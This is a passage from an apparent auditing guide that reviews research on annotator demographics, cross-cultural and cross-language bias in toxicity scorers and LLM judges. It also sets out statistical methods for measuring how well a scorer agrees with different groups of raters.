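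Those false positive rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, so they don't measure bias in the labels. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on other tweets and compared the results by dialect and by the author's race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American and 13.5% for tweets by white people. Interpreting this gap as bias requires assuming that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, an assumption the researchers stated but did not test.

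They also tested whether instructions affected how crowdworkers judged if tweets could offend anyone. Each set of instructions went to a separate group, and about three quarters of the workers were white. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" under ordinary instructions, compared with 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, changing the wording lowered the share of "yes" answers by 9 to 12 percentage points without changing the kind of people hired, so the auditor needs the exact guidelines as well as the workers' demographics.

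*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) connected labels to particular kinds of annotator, which the 2019 study had not done. It asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their identity and beliefs. On anti-Black posts, offensiveness ratings had a correlation of −0.51 with a scale of racist beliefs and −0.37 with conservative politics. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each accounts for, about 26% and 14%. Race accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this mostly white pool, with Black annotators giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59.

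A second study came closer to ordinary labelling work, with 173 annotators rating 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The link with racist beliefs was in the same direction as in the first study but much weaker. Conservative annotators also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

In the first of these two studies, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, so hiring more Black annotators might not have removed the bias that appeared in 2019. When a developer reports a racially balanced pool, the auditor should also ask about annotators' beliefs that bear on the label. The second study measured each belief with a single question, so collecting this information need not take long.

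Sap and colleagues also examined whose ratings Perspective API's scores resembled. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The researchers call this a pilot. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

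### Pools built for comparison

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Google and Jigsaw, compared groups more directly. Three pools of American raters labelled the same 25,500 news comments, with five raters from each pool rating every comment. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither.

On average, the rater pools barely differed. The odds that a control rater would call a comment more toxic were 0.957 times those for an LGBTQ rater, and African American raters did not differ significantly from control raters. From these averages alone, the choice of pool would seem to hardly matter.

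The ratings of individual comments are evidence against that conclusion. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. The differences went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the totals. Of the comments with these large differences, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with identical averages. Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, marked the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic.

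Some of the 12% is chance. An average of five ratings is unstable, so two control pools would also have differed by a point on some comments, but the study had no second control pool to measure how many. On the other hand, every rater had first scored at least 75% on a screening test, which may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous comments about the two identities out of the test to avoid prescribing the answers.

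They also trained a classifier on each pool's labels and compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training labels from | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| African American pool | 0.71 | 0.91 |

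The ranking of the toxicity models reverses between the two public test sets. Other annotators labelled those sets, and Goyal and colleagues observe that these annotators in effect decide which model counts as the best. When a developer cites a high test score, the auditor should make the same six requests of whoever built the test.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Such datasets usually have three to five raters per item, but for one part of DICES, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

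Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Safety experts at Google labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority verdict "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. A safety report based on the expert labels would therefore put the chatbot's rate of unsafe conversations 26 percentage points higher than one based on the majority verdicts.

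Using many raters did not produce a consensus, and Aroyo and colleagues found more disagreement in a diverse pool. Two things to check in the recruitment record are how removing raters changed the pool and why they were removed. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, 49 of the remaining 104 belonged to Generation Z, so the ages were less balanced than planned. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label. This test catches people who click without reading, but it could also remove someone who sincerely found all the conversations safe.

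### How much demographics explain

Hu and Collier estimated that annotators' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in labels in ten datasets. Their method separates differences between texts from differences between people. For comparison, similar characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Some of the datasets included annotators' attitudes and habits as well as demographics, so the low figures are not for demographics alone.

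One of the ten was the 173-annotator study by Sap and colleagues, where characteristics, including attitudes, explained only 4.5%. The figure is low partly because the method gives each characteristic one average effect across all posts. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and posts in African American English as more offensive, by almost the same amount (the second result narrowly missed statistical significance). These opposite effects mostly cancel out in an average. An auditor should therefore compare groups topic by topic, because a value classifier could lean one way on religion and the other way on policing and still look balanced overall.

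Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help a model predict how a particular annotator will label a text. The fallacy is assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. They used toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and started with a model that had already learned from each annotator's own labels. They added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the original model or the random groups.

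This is strong evidence that demographics add little once a model has a person's past labels, but it does not show that they are useless without those labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this case in a later study, *Beyond Demographics*. They combined 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations (using DICES). They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict individual labels in four ways: from the text alone; from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education; from the text plus a code identifying the annotator; and from all of these.

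For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and a code identifying each annotator improved them much more. Using demographics with the code made no substantial difference compared with using the code alone. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The small gain for familiar annotators was misleading because it came mainly from people with a combination of attributes that nobody else shared. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a college degree, those four facts identify her, and the model can use them to learn her personal labelling habits. Common combinations showed no consistent gain.

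The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions, while identifying codes did worse than the text alone. Both Orlikowski studies use only American annotators and mostly test broad samples of text. Group differences may be larger where a text concerns the group itself, as Goyal and colleagues' comments suggest.

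Two groups of annotators can differ even when group membership is a poor predictor of how an individual labels. In the example of older and younger annotators, an auditor who knows only an annotator's age can guess the label correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% without it, and age explains 1% of the variation in the labels. Yet switching from an all-older to an all-younger pool changes the majority label on many answers, because voting amplifies a small tendency that the pool's annotators share.

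Demographics are therefore useful for checking a pool of annotators, but they are a poor substitute for asking people. A developer may claim to have represented a missing group by prompting a language model to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old rural voter. Hu and Collier tested such prompts and found modest improvements on some datasets and models and none on others. The auditor should not count these simulated annotators as members of the group.

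In these studies, an annotator's past labels are the best predictor of their new ones. Beliefs are the next best when they bear directly on the text, as racist beliefs do on anti-Black posts. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study of sexism labels in which attitudes related to the task also mattered more than demographics. Nobody has shown that stated values generally predict labels better than demographics do.

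### What a majority vote hides

Merging the labels removes the evidence of these differences. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) describes four collections of social media posts and comments that annotators had rated on four- or five-point scales for hate, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. Annotators were unanimous on between 0.5% and 36% of the texts, depending on the collection. In two of the collections, the most common rating had no more than half of the votes on about 60% of the texts, so the "majority" label often did not represent a majority of annotators.

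Disagreement among annotators affects how an auditor should read a classifier's accuracy. Suppose five annotators label each of 100 responses as one-sided or not. They are unanimous on 50 responses and split three to two on the other 50. A classifier that reproduces every majority label has an accuracy of 100% when measured against those labels. But it contradicts two of the five annotators on each split response, so it matches only 80% of all 500 individual judgments, which is the most that any classifier giving one label per response could match.

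In the datasets that Lai and colleagues describe, annotators disagreed with the most common rating between 26% and 47% of the time on average. Some of these disagreements are only one point on the scale, and some are mistakes that the annotator would correct on a second reading, so counting every one as a real difference of opinion would exaggerate the problem.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate random inconsistency in annotators' labels from stable differences of opinion. They estimated how consistently annotators would repeat their own labels, used this to remove the random part of the disagreement, and compared the classifier's predictions with the stable opinions that remained. On a toxicity task, the same classifier scoring the same comments had an AUC of 0.95 against the merged labels but 0.73 against individual opinions. The higher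 figure measures how well the classifier predicts the outcome of a vote, while the lower one is closer to what a randomly chosen reader would experience.

With unmerged labels, an auditor can measure how much the make-up of the pool matters:

1. Take a majority vote within each group separately, and count the texts on which the groups' labels differ.
2. Shuffle the annotators between groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and count again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
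3. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones, separately for each topic.

Suppose conservative and liberal annotators produce different labels on 15% of texts about religion. If the same annotators are shuffled into random groups and those groups differ on 14%, nearly all of the 15% is ordinary disagreement between individuals. If the shuffled groups differ on only 4%, politics is affecting the labels, and the developer has to justify the mix of annotators. The test requires several annotators from each group to label every text. If only one or two from each group did, the auditor can compare how often each group uses the label across all texts on a topic, as long as the groups labelled similar texts.

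### Keeping annotators separate in the model

One fix is to take the majority vote after training instead of before. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) describes a model that processes all text with one shared language model but has a separate final layer for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. For a new text, the model predicts the label each annotator would give. Developers can still take a majority vote over these predictions, but they can also see how much the annotators are predicted to disagree.

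Suppose such a model predicts that 52 of 100 annotators would call an answer hostile to tradition. A conventional classifier trained on merged labels would return "hostile", perhaps with high confidence if similar answers usually got that label. The separate predictions show an almost even split, and the auditor can see which annotators are on each side.

The 2025 tests by Orlikowski and colleagues support this approach, although they used an identifying code for each annotator instead of a separate layer. On disputed texts, a model given the codes predicted the spread of ratings more accurately than a model trained on the text alone. The approach also works with large pools of annotators. The 2023 study fitted separate layers for all 5,002 of its annotators, who had labelled an average of only 22 comments each. But the gain is limited to people in the training data, so if a developer hired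 no religious annotators, separate layers will not supply their opinions.

Jury learning lets the user of a classifier decide whose predicted labels count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's rating of a text, using methods from systems that recommend films or products. The user specifies a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system fills the seats with annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the text, and combines the predictions.

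The choice of jury can change the result. Suppose five in six conservative annotators and one in six liberal annotators would call an answer hostile to tradition. If a quarter of the original pool was conservative and the rest liberal, a jury of twelve with the same proportions would vote about 8 to 4 that the answer is not hostile. A jury of six conservatives and six liberals would be expected to tie 6 to 6. In a trial by Gordon and colleagues, practitioners chose juries that changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

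For an auditor, the main advantage of a jury is that the weighting of groups is written down and open to challenge. A conventional classifier also weights groups, but the weighting depends on who happened to sign up to label the data. Using a jury does not settle which weighting is right, because equal seats for two parties, seats in proportion to the population, and extra seats for the people a text is about are all defensible and can give different labels.

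The contribution of the demographic part of the model is less clear. Gordon and colleagues found that their full model did much better than one that used group information alone. But according to the 2025 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues, Gordon's team did not compare it with a model that had individual codes but no demographics. Since demographics hardly helped to predict the labels of new annotators in the 2025 tests, a seat reserved for "a Black woman over 60" represents only the particular women in the dataset who fit that description. The auditor should ask how many there are, because if there are only two, the seat will reflect those two people's labelling habits however many juries are drawn.

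## Testing the labels and the scores across cultures and languages

Most of these studies used American annotators, and some of the newest safety datasets do too. The annotators for *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, were all based in the United States and labelled only English prompts. Developers may still use a scorer built on such labels to rate chatbot answers in Hindi or German, for readers who would have labelled those answers differently.

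### Four reasons for different labels

Suppose annotators in two countries rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly this made-up chatbot answer rejects tradition: "If caring for your father is wearing you out, a care home is a perfectly good choice." The average rating is 4 in one country and 2 in the other. The gap could have four causes:

- Norms: people in the first country regard care at home as a duty, so the advice breaks with tradition there.
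- Knowledge of the context: annotators in one country picture a comfortable residence, and those in the other picture an institution for people without families.
- Translation: the translator chose a word for "care home" that sounds closer to "asylum".
- Use of the rating scale: both groups find the answer mildly untraditional, but the first group picks high numbers more readily.

Only a difference in norms is a disagreement about values. Annotators who lack context need background notes, a translation problem needs a better translator, and a scale problem needs an adjustment to the ratings. Average ratings alone don't show which fix is needed. For instance, the gap in agreement between ValueEval's German and Greek teams could have several of these causes.

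### The same texts in many countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. They rated how offensive they found 4,554 social media comments, and every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region. All the comments were in English and all the participants reported reading it well, so translation cannot explain the differences between regions.

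A companion analysis, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and a group of East and Southeast Asian countries. But with so many ratings, even small differences are statistically significant. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. An annotator's country therefore poorly predicts how they will label a text, although majority voting can magnify small national differences.

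Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive language". The definition reduced regional differences in this half, but they were still significant, so annotators from different regions are not interchangeable even when they share a definition.

The participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral beliefs. How much they valued care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination) explained part of the regional differences. People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average gave ratings 0.14 points higher, while the country's average had no significant effect.

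The rates of "I do not understand this message" are harder to interpret. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asian group. If the answer measured understanding, the countries where most people speak English as a first language should have had the lowest rates. Some participants may be more willing to admit confusion. An auditor who wants to know whether annotators understood a reference should ask them what it means.

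Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) also used only English texts in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Five annotators from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled all 1,580 posts in their dataset, CREHate, as hateful or not. The majority labels of all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between two countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

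Most of this disagreement is ordinary disagreement between individuals. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 annotators of each post, the groups' majority labels matched on about 81% of posts. Majority labels from two countries matched on an average of 78.8%, only about two points lower. The figure for Singapore and South Africa is too low to be chance, but some of the gap may come from the kind of person each recruitment platform attracts rather than from nationality. The researchers recruited Singaporeans through one platform, Americans through another, and everyone else through a third.

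Two of the researchers examined 400 posts to find out why their labels differed between countries. They attributed 44% of the cases to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, such as strong opinions on a divisive topic. Other posts required local knowledge. In one, the writer asked what married men would do after "the repeal of 377A", which makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know that Section 377A was Singapore's law against sex between men.

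### Labels for AI outputs

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both the demographics and the countries of their annotators, and found eight, including D3CODE, CREHate and the DICES chatbot conversations. In six of these, cultural background improved predictions of people's ratings even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was usually small, with culture accounting for a further 1% to 7% of the stable differences between annotators in five of the six datasets.

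The researchers then used the World Values Survey to sort countries into four groups, based on whether each country is more traditional or secular and whether its people prioritise survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could analyse, about 10% of the texts were probably unsafe in the view of exactly one group. Of the 990 DICES conversations, 107 were probably unsafe only to the annotators in India and 23 only to those in the United States. A developer who hired only American annotators would probably have labelled those 107 conversations as safe.

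The 10% figure is rough. It falls to about 3% when the researchers require a probability above 70% instead of 50%. A group also needed only three ratings to count, so random groups of annotators would probably have split on some of these texts too. The counts do not show why the Indian and American annotators differed. The result would look the same whether Indian annotators had stricter norms or were just readier to answer "unsafe".

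Language models are not a reliable substitute for the missing annotators. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four models could predict each group's verdicts. On D3CODE, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". A model trained to find texts that divide the groups reached an F1 of 0.72, but flagging every text would have scored about 0.67. Such a model may help an auditor choose which texts to send to annotators first.

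*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of harm in text-to-image systems, gave LLM judges regional personas. Each region's persona rated that region's culture-specific items as more harmful than the other personas did. On North American items, for example, the North American persona gave an average of 7.52 out of 10 and the others 6.17. These scores show only how a model portrays each region, so they don't establish that the judges are culturally sensitive. One drawback of the personas was that Eastern ones rated harm specific to Western cultures about 0.2 points lower than a judge without a persona did.

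### Scores that change with the language

A scorer can also add differences that native readers would not recognise. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) studied how Perspective API, a toxicity detector that scores texts from 0 to 1, treats German. For more than a million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in each language, the median score was 0.132 in German and 0.026 in Italian. These figures alone do not show that German speakers argued more rudely, because the scorer may have added to the gap.

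Nogara and colleagues machine-translated tweets into English and scored the translations. In a random sample of 10,000, the German originals scored a median of 0.085 higher than their English versions, while for Italian the median difference was −0.006. The Italian tweets are a useful control because, if machine translation generally softened insults, the Italian originals should also have scored higher than their translations.

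Translation from German might still soften insults more than translation from Italian. The researchers checked this by translating Italian tweets into both German and English, and got similar results. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all German scores, which suggests a technical fault in the model.

The practical effect depends on the cut-off. At 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. The study did not have native speakers rate the two versions, so it shows that the scores are inconsistent but not which is closer to human judgment.

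Other errors come from words that a scorer hasn't learned. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, gave Perspective API an English sentence that opened with a severe insult. The sentence scored 0.97 for toxicity with the insult in English, but 0.10 with the equivalent Hindi word, which is common in Indian posts written in English. The classifier also made the opposite error, scoring "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. An average over Indian posts could hide both errors, because one raises scores and the other lowers them.

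Ghosh and colleagues then asked 25 people in each of seven countries how offensive certain words were. In India, words such as "muslim" and "hindu" raised the classifier's scores, but local raters found these words, as a group, no more offensive than words that barely changed the scores. In Nigeria, raters found the corresponding group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected. Without local raters, the researchers would have mistaken some of the Nigerian scores for errors.

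LLM judges show similar problems. In the CREHate study, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed (95.3% versus 87.1%), so inconsistent labelling in Singapore does not explain it. Adding "in Singapore" to the prompt slightly lowered GPT-4's match with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%. GPT-4 is now old, so an auditor would have to repeat this test on the current judge.

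Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six LLM judges the same chatbot responses in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges were least consistent across languages on whether a response took account of cultural cues. On questions about finance and similar topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on this criterion matched 89% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19 because most of the matches came from one very common answer, as in the earlier example of rare labels. The study had no human ratings of the translations, so some verdicts may have changed for good reason, because the translation altered the response.

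In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 language models on 5,000 Bangla comments. They told each model to label the comments as an annotator with a particular identity, then changed only the identity. Switching "journalist" to "not journalist" changed 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, while switching "female" to "not female" changed less than 1% of the labels from Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model.

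Stable labels can still be wrong, and that Qwen model's F1 for the female identity was only about 0.41. Similar labels, such as "offensive" and "harmful", may be part of the problem, since F1 rose when the researchers removed similar labels. They did not run the same test in English, so the low scores cannot be attributed to Bangla alone. Most of the models are also old now. Still, the study shows that an auditor should keep the annotator's identity in a judge's prompt fixed when comparing languages.

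Outsiders can measure such gaps more easily than they can explain them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw never documented the demographics of Perspective API's annotators. The service closes on 31 December 2026, but the same problem could arise with its successors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that developers validate a scorer separately in every language it supports and publish each result.

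### A test with parallel texts

An auditor can look for the four causes, and for bias in the scorer itself, with a few hundred texts. For German and English, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect about 200 chatbot answers on the topics under study, half of them written in each language. If all the originals were in one language, the auditor could not separate the effect of language from the effect of being a translation.
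2. Have one translator translate each answer and another, who has not seen the original, translate it back. Compare the result with the original, and correct or drop pairs whose meaning has changed.
3. Add 10 to 20 calibration texts on which both groups should agree, ranging from a train timetable to an explicit threat.
4. Ask at least ten native speakers living in each place to rate every text in their own language, using the same guide. Recruit both groups in the same way. Record where people have lived longest or were born, which Saakyan and colleagues prefer to current residence as a sign of cultural background.
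5. Give a random half of each group short notes explaining local references.
6. Ask bilingual people from one country to rate the answers too, with each person seeing only one version of each.
7. Run the scorer on both versions of every text.

Back-translation can miss a change of tone. A German phrase may sound harsher than "wearing you out" and still be translated back as "wearing you out", so the test also needs bilingual raters. Parallel texts also rarely contain expressions that exist in only one place, like the Hindi insult. The auditor should therefore add locally written texts and compare the scorer with local raters on them.

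Translating everything into English before scoring it does not reliably avoid the problem. *Translate, Then Detect* (2025) found that, for toxicity, the benefit depends strongly on translation quality and on how much data exists for the language. The method is therefore least dependable for the languages in which scorers have the least training data.

### Checking that equal judgments get equal scores

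Before comparing the groups' ratings, the auditor has to check for measurement invariance. This means that people with the same underlying judgment give the same rating, whichever group they belong to. A simple way to describe how people use a scale is

$$\text{rating} = \text{start} + \text{stretch} \times \text{judgment}$$

The start is the rating a group gives when it sees nothing wrong, and the stretch is how much its ratings rise as its judgment gets more severe. Ratings can be compared across groups if both numbers are the same in each.

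Suppose group A rates the timetable 1 and the threat 5 on average, while group B, which avoids the ends of the scale, rates them 2 and 4. A rating of 3.5 from group B is three quarters of the way from its timetable rating to its threat rating, which corresponds to a 4 from group A. The two groups therefore agree about a chatbot answer that averages 4 in group A and 3.5 in group B, but disagree about one that averages 3.5 in both.

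This correction assumes that the groups agree about the calibration texts. The auditor can test this assumption by using 10 to 20 of them. If one text implies a different correction from most of the others, it probably involves a difference in norms or context, and the auditor should leave it out.

The auditor can test the scorer the same way, by selecting pairs of texts that native speakers rate equally after the correction and comparing their scores. If the German versions average 0.30 and the English ones 0.20, the scorer is biased against German, and a cut-off of 0.25 would flag many answers in German but not in English.

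| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The groups' ratings differ in the same way on nearly all texts, including the calibration texts | Use of the rating scale |
| The gap is smaller among raters who read the background notes | Knowledge of the context |
| Bilingual raters from one country rate the two versions differently | Translation |
| A gap remains on certain topics after the auditor has dealt with scale, context and translation | Norms |
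| Native speakers rate both versions equally, but the scorer does not | Language bias in the scorer |
| The scorer shows the same gap as the native speakers | The scorer follows local judgments |

A gap between countries may have several causes at once. The auditor should also compare each gap with the gaps between randomly shuffled groups, as in the CREHate study. In the bilingual comparison, the raters may differ from their neighbours in education or outlook. A difference between their ratings of the two versions is still good evidence of a translation problem, but the level of their ratings may not represent the country.

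### One global standard or several local ones

If the groups still differ after these checks, the people running the evaluation have to decide whose norms the reference labels should follow. A single standard makes results comparable across countries. If each country applies its own, a chatbot could have 5% of its answers labeled unsafe in one country and 10% in another, even if the answers are equivalent.

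A single standard can also protect minorities from a hostile local majority. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of a post that congratulated Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 annotators from secular countries that emphasise self-expression labelled it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that emphasise survival. Five annotators are too few to represent a culture, but the example shows how a local standard could allow an attack on gay people. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a society's cultural values can conflict with fairness to marginalised groups within it.

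However, someone has to set a global standard, and it may miss offence that they do not feel. None of the 8 annotators from the secular, self-expression group saw harm in a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and told it to "wise up", while all 5 from a more traditional group did. Worldwide use does not make a product's standard neutral either. In the D3CODE data, Perspective API's scores were closest to the majority labels from Latin America and Arab countries and furthest from those in Oceania and the East and Southeast Asian group.

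Local standards have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Individuals differ far more than countries do, so a national standard still goes against the judgment of many people in that country. Davani and colleagues decline to call any culture's labels more correct than another's. They add that a group's greater sensitivity to offence does not by itself mean it should have different moderation rules.

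The choice should depend on the claim. An evaluator who claims that a chatbot is more biased in German than in English needs one definition of bias and comparable scores in both languages. Claiming that a chatbot is safe for users in India requires labels from people in India rather than from Americans.

An evaluation can also combine evidence that is comparable across countries with evidence specific to each culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey that did this by asking both standard questions and open questions about each culture's concerns. It also asked whether any part of the respondent's culture should never appear in generative AI tools. A safety evaluation could similarly score every chatbot under one shared definition and under each country's labels. If the chatbots rank the same each time, the choice of standard matters little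 for that comparison. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish all the rankings and name the topics that caused the change.

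## Measuring agreement with people, group by group

People who read a chatbot's answers differ in age, religion, ethnicity and belief even within one country, and a scorer may match the judgments of some groups much better than others. Validation studies usually publish one figure for agreement with all their raters, and that figure mainly reflects the largest group.

Suppose a developer checks a classifier that flags responses as hostile to tradition. Group A supplies 80% of the raters and group B the other 20% (the groups and numbers are made up). A typical member of A flags 20% of the responses, a typical member of B flags 35%, and the classifier flags 20%. For 200 responses, the comparison might look like this:

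| | Member of group A | Member of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 28 | 25 |
| Only the classifier flags | 12 | 15 |
| Only the rater flags | 12 | 45 |
| Neither flags | 148 | 115 |
| Agreement | 88% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Share of the rater's flags that the classifier misses | 30% | 64% |

Pooled agreement is 0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 70%, or 84.4%, even though the classifier misses nearly two thirds of what group B flags. Group B's weight is so small that pooled agreement would still be 80.4% if agreement with B fell to 50%.

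The groups differ more in kappa than in raw agreement. Given how often each flags responses, the classifier and a member of B would agree on 59% of responses by chance, so their observed agreement of 70% is 11 points above chance, out of a possible 41.

Lowering the classifier's cut-off would fix only part of this disagreement. The classifier flags 40 responses and the member of B flags 70, so they would disagree on at least 30 even if the member of B agreed with every flag the classifier made. A lower cut-off would add flags and could remove some of those disagreements, but the classifier would still flag the 15 responses that it flags now and B accepts.

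### The noise ceiling

Before calling 70% a failure, the auditor has to know how often members of group B agree with each other, which is B's noise ceiling. To measure this, the auditor pairs members of B who labelled the same responses and computes the same statistics for the pairs as for the classifier. The last two columns below show two possible results.

| | Classifier and a member of B | Two members of B, if B is divided | Two members of B, if B is united |
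|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 70% | 72% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Share of one rater's flags that the other misses | 64% | 40% | 14% |

If members of B mostly agree with each other, the classifier is clearly a poor substitute for them. If they often disagree, 70% is close to the agreement another member would reach, and much of the disagreement would remain whatever the developer did. Even then, the last row is evidence against the classifier, because its disagreements with B mostly come from leaving responses unflagged. Two members of B miss each other's flags about equally often, so division within B could explain scattered disagreement but not this consistent lean.

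"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a scorer can exceed it. Suppose that, for each response, four in five members of a group choose one of two labels and the rest choose the other. Two randomly chosen members would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a scorer that always gave the majority's label would agree with a randomly chosen member 80% of the time. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor should compare the scorer with individual raters, not with the group's majority label.

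*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a ceiling of this kind to test 54 LLM judges. The judges and three human raters scored 1,994 answers against known correct answers, and the average kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.801. By the paper's criteria, 27 judges passed, of which 23 fell within the normal range of human variation and four exceeded it, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813.

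All the raters were professionals based in North America with at least a bachelor's degree, and they had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before starting. The 0.801 is therefore the ceiling for a narrow, trained group on a task with right answers. An auditor of a value classifier has to measure a new ceiling for each group on the label being audited.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a formal test. A program repeatedly draws a sample of texts with several human labels each, replaces one label per text with the LLM judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than a set margin (10% by default) in at least 95% of the draws. With a human alpha of 0.40, for example, disagreement is 0.60, so a 10% increase would lower alpha to 0.34.

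Across 20 datasets, judges with the default prompt passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. A judge that passes with all raters pooled can still fail within a group. On the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only one passed within every group.

The test is also unreliable for a group whose members barely agree with each other. Suppose a group's alpha is 0.10 and the judge labels at random. Replacing one member of a panel of three with this judge would lower alpha to about 0.03. That loss of 0.07 is within the default margin of 0.09, so the random judge would pass if the sample were large enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, the auditor should report that the group has no shared standard on this label, rather than treat a pass as evidence for the scorer.

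### Designing the study

A subgroup study takes six steps:

1. Choose the groups and the main comparisons before collecting any labels. For a tradition label, the groups might be religious and non-religious people, or the voters of different parties.
2. Draw responses at random from the outputs that the scorer will score in practice, including some from every chatbot under comparison. Extra responses on contested topics are useful, but the auditor should analyse them separately, because they make agreement look worse than it is in ordinary use.
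3. Recruit every group through the same channel, at the same pay, and give them the same guide.
4. Have at least three members of each group label every response without seeing the scorer's output. With one member per group there are no pairs, and so no noise ceiling.
5. Store every label with codes for the response, the rater and the rater's groups. Do not merge the labels.
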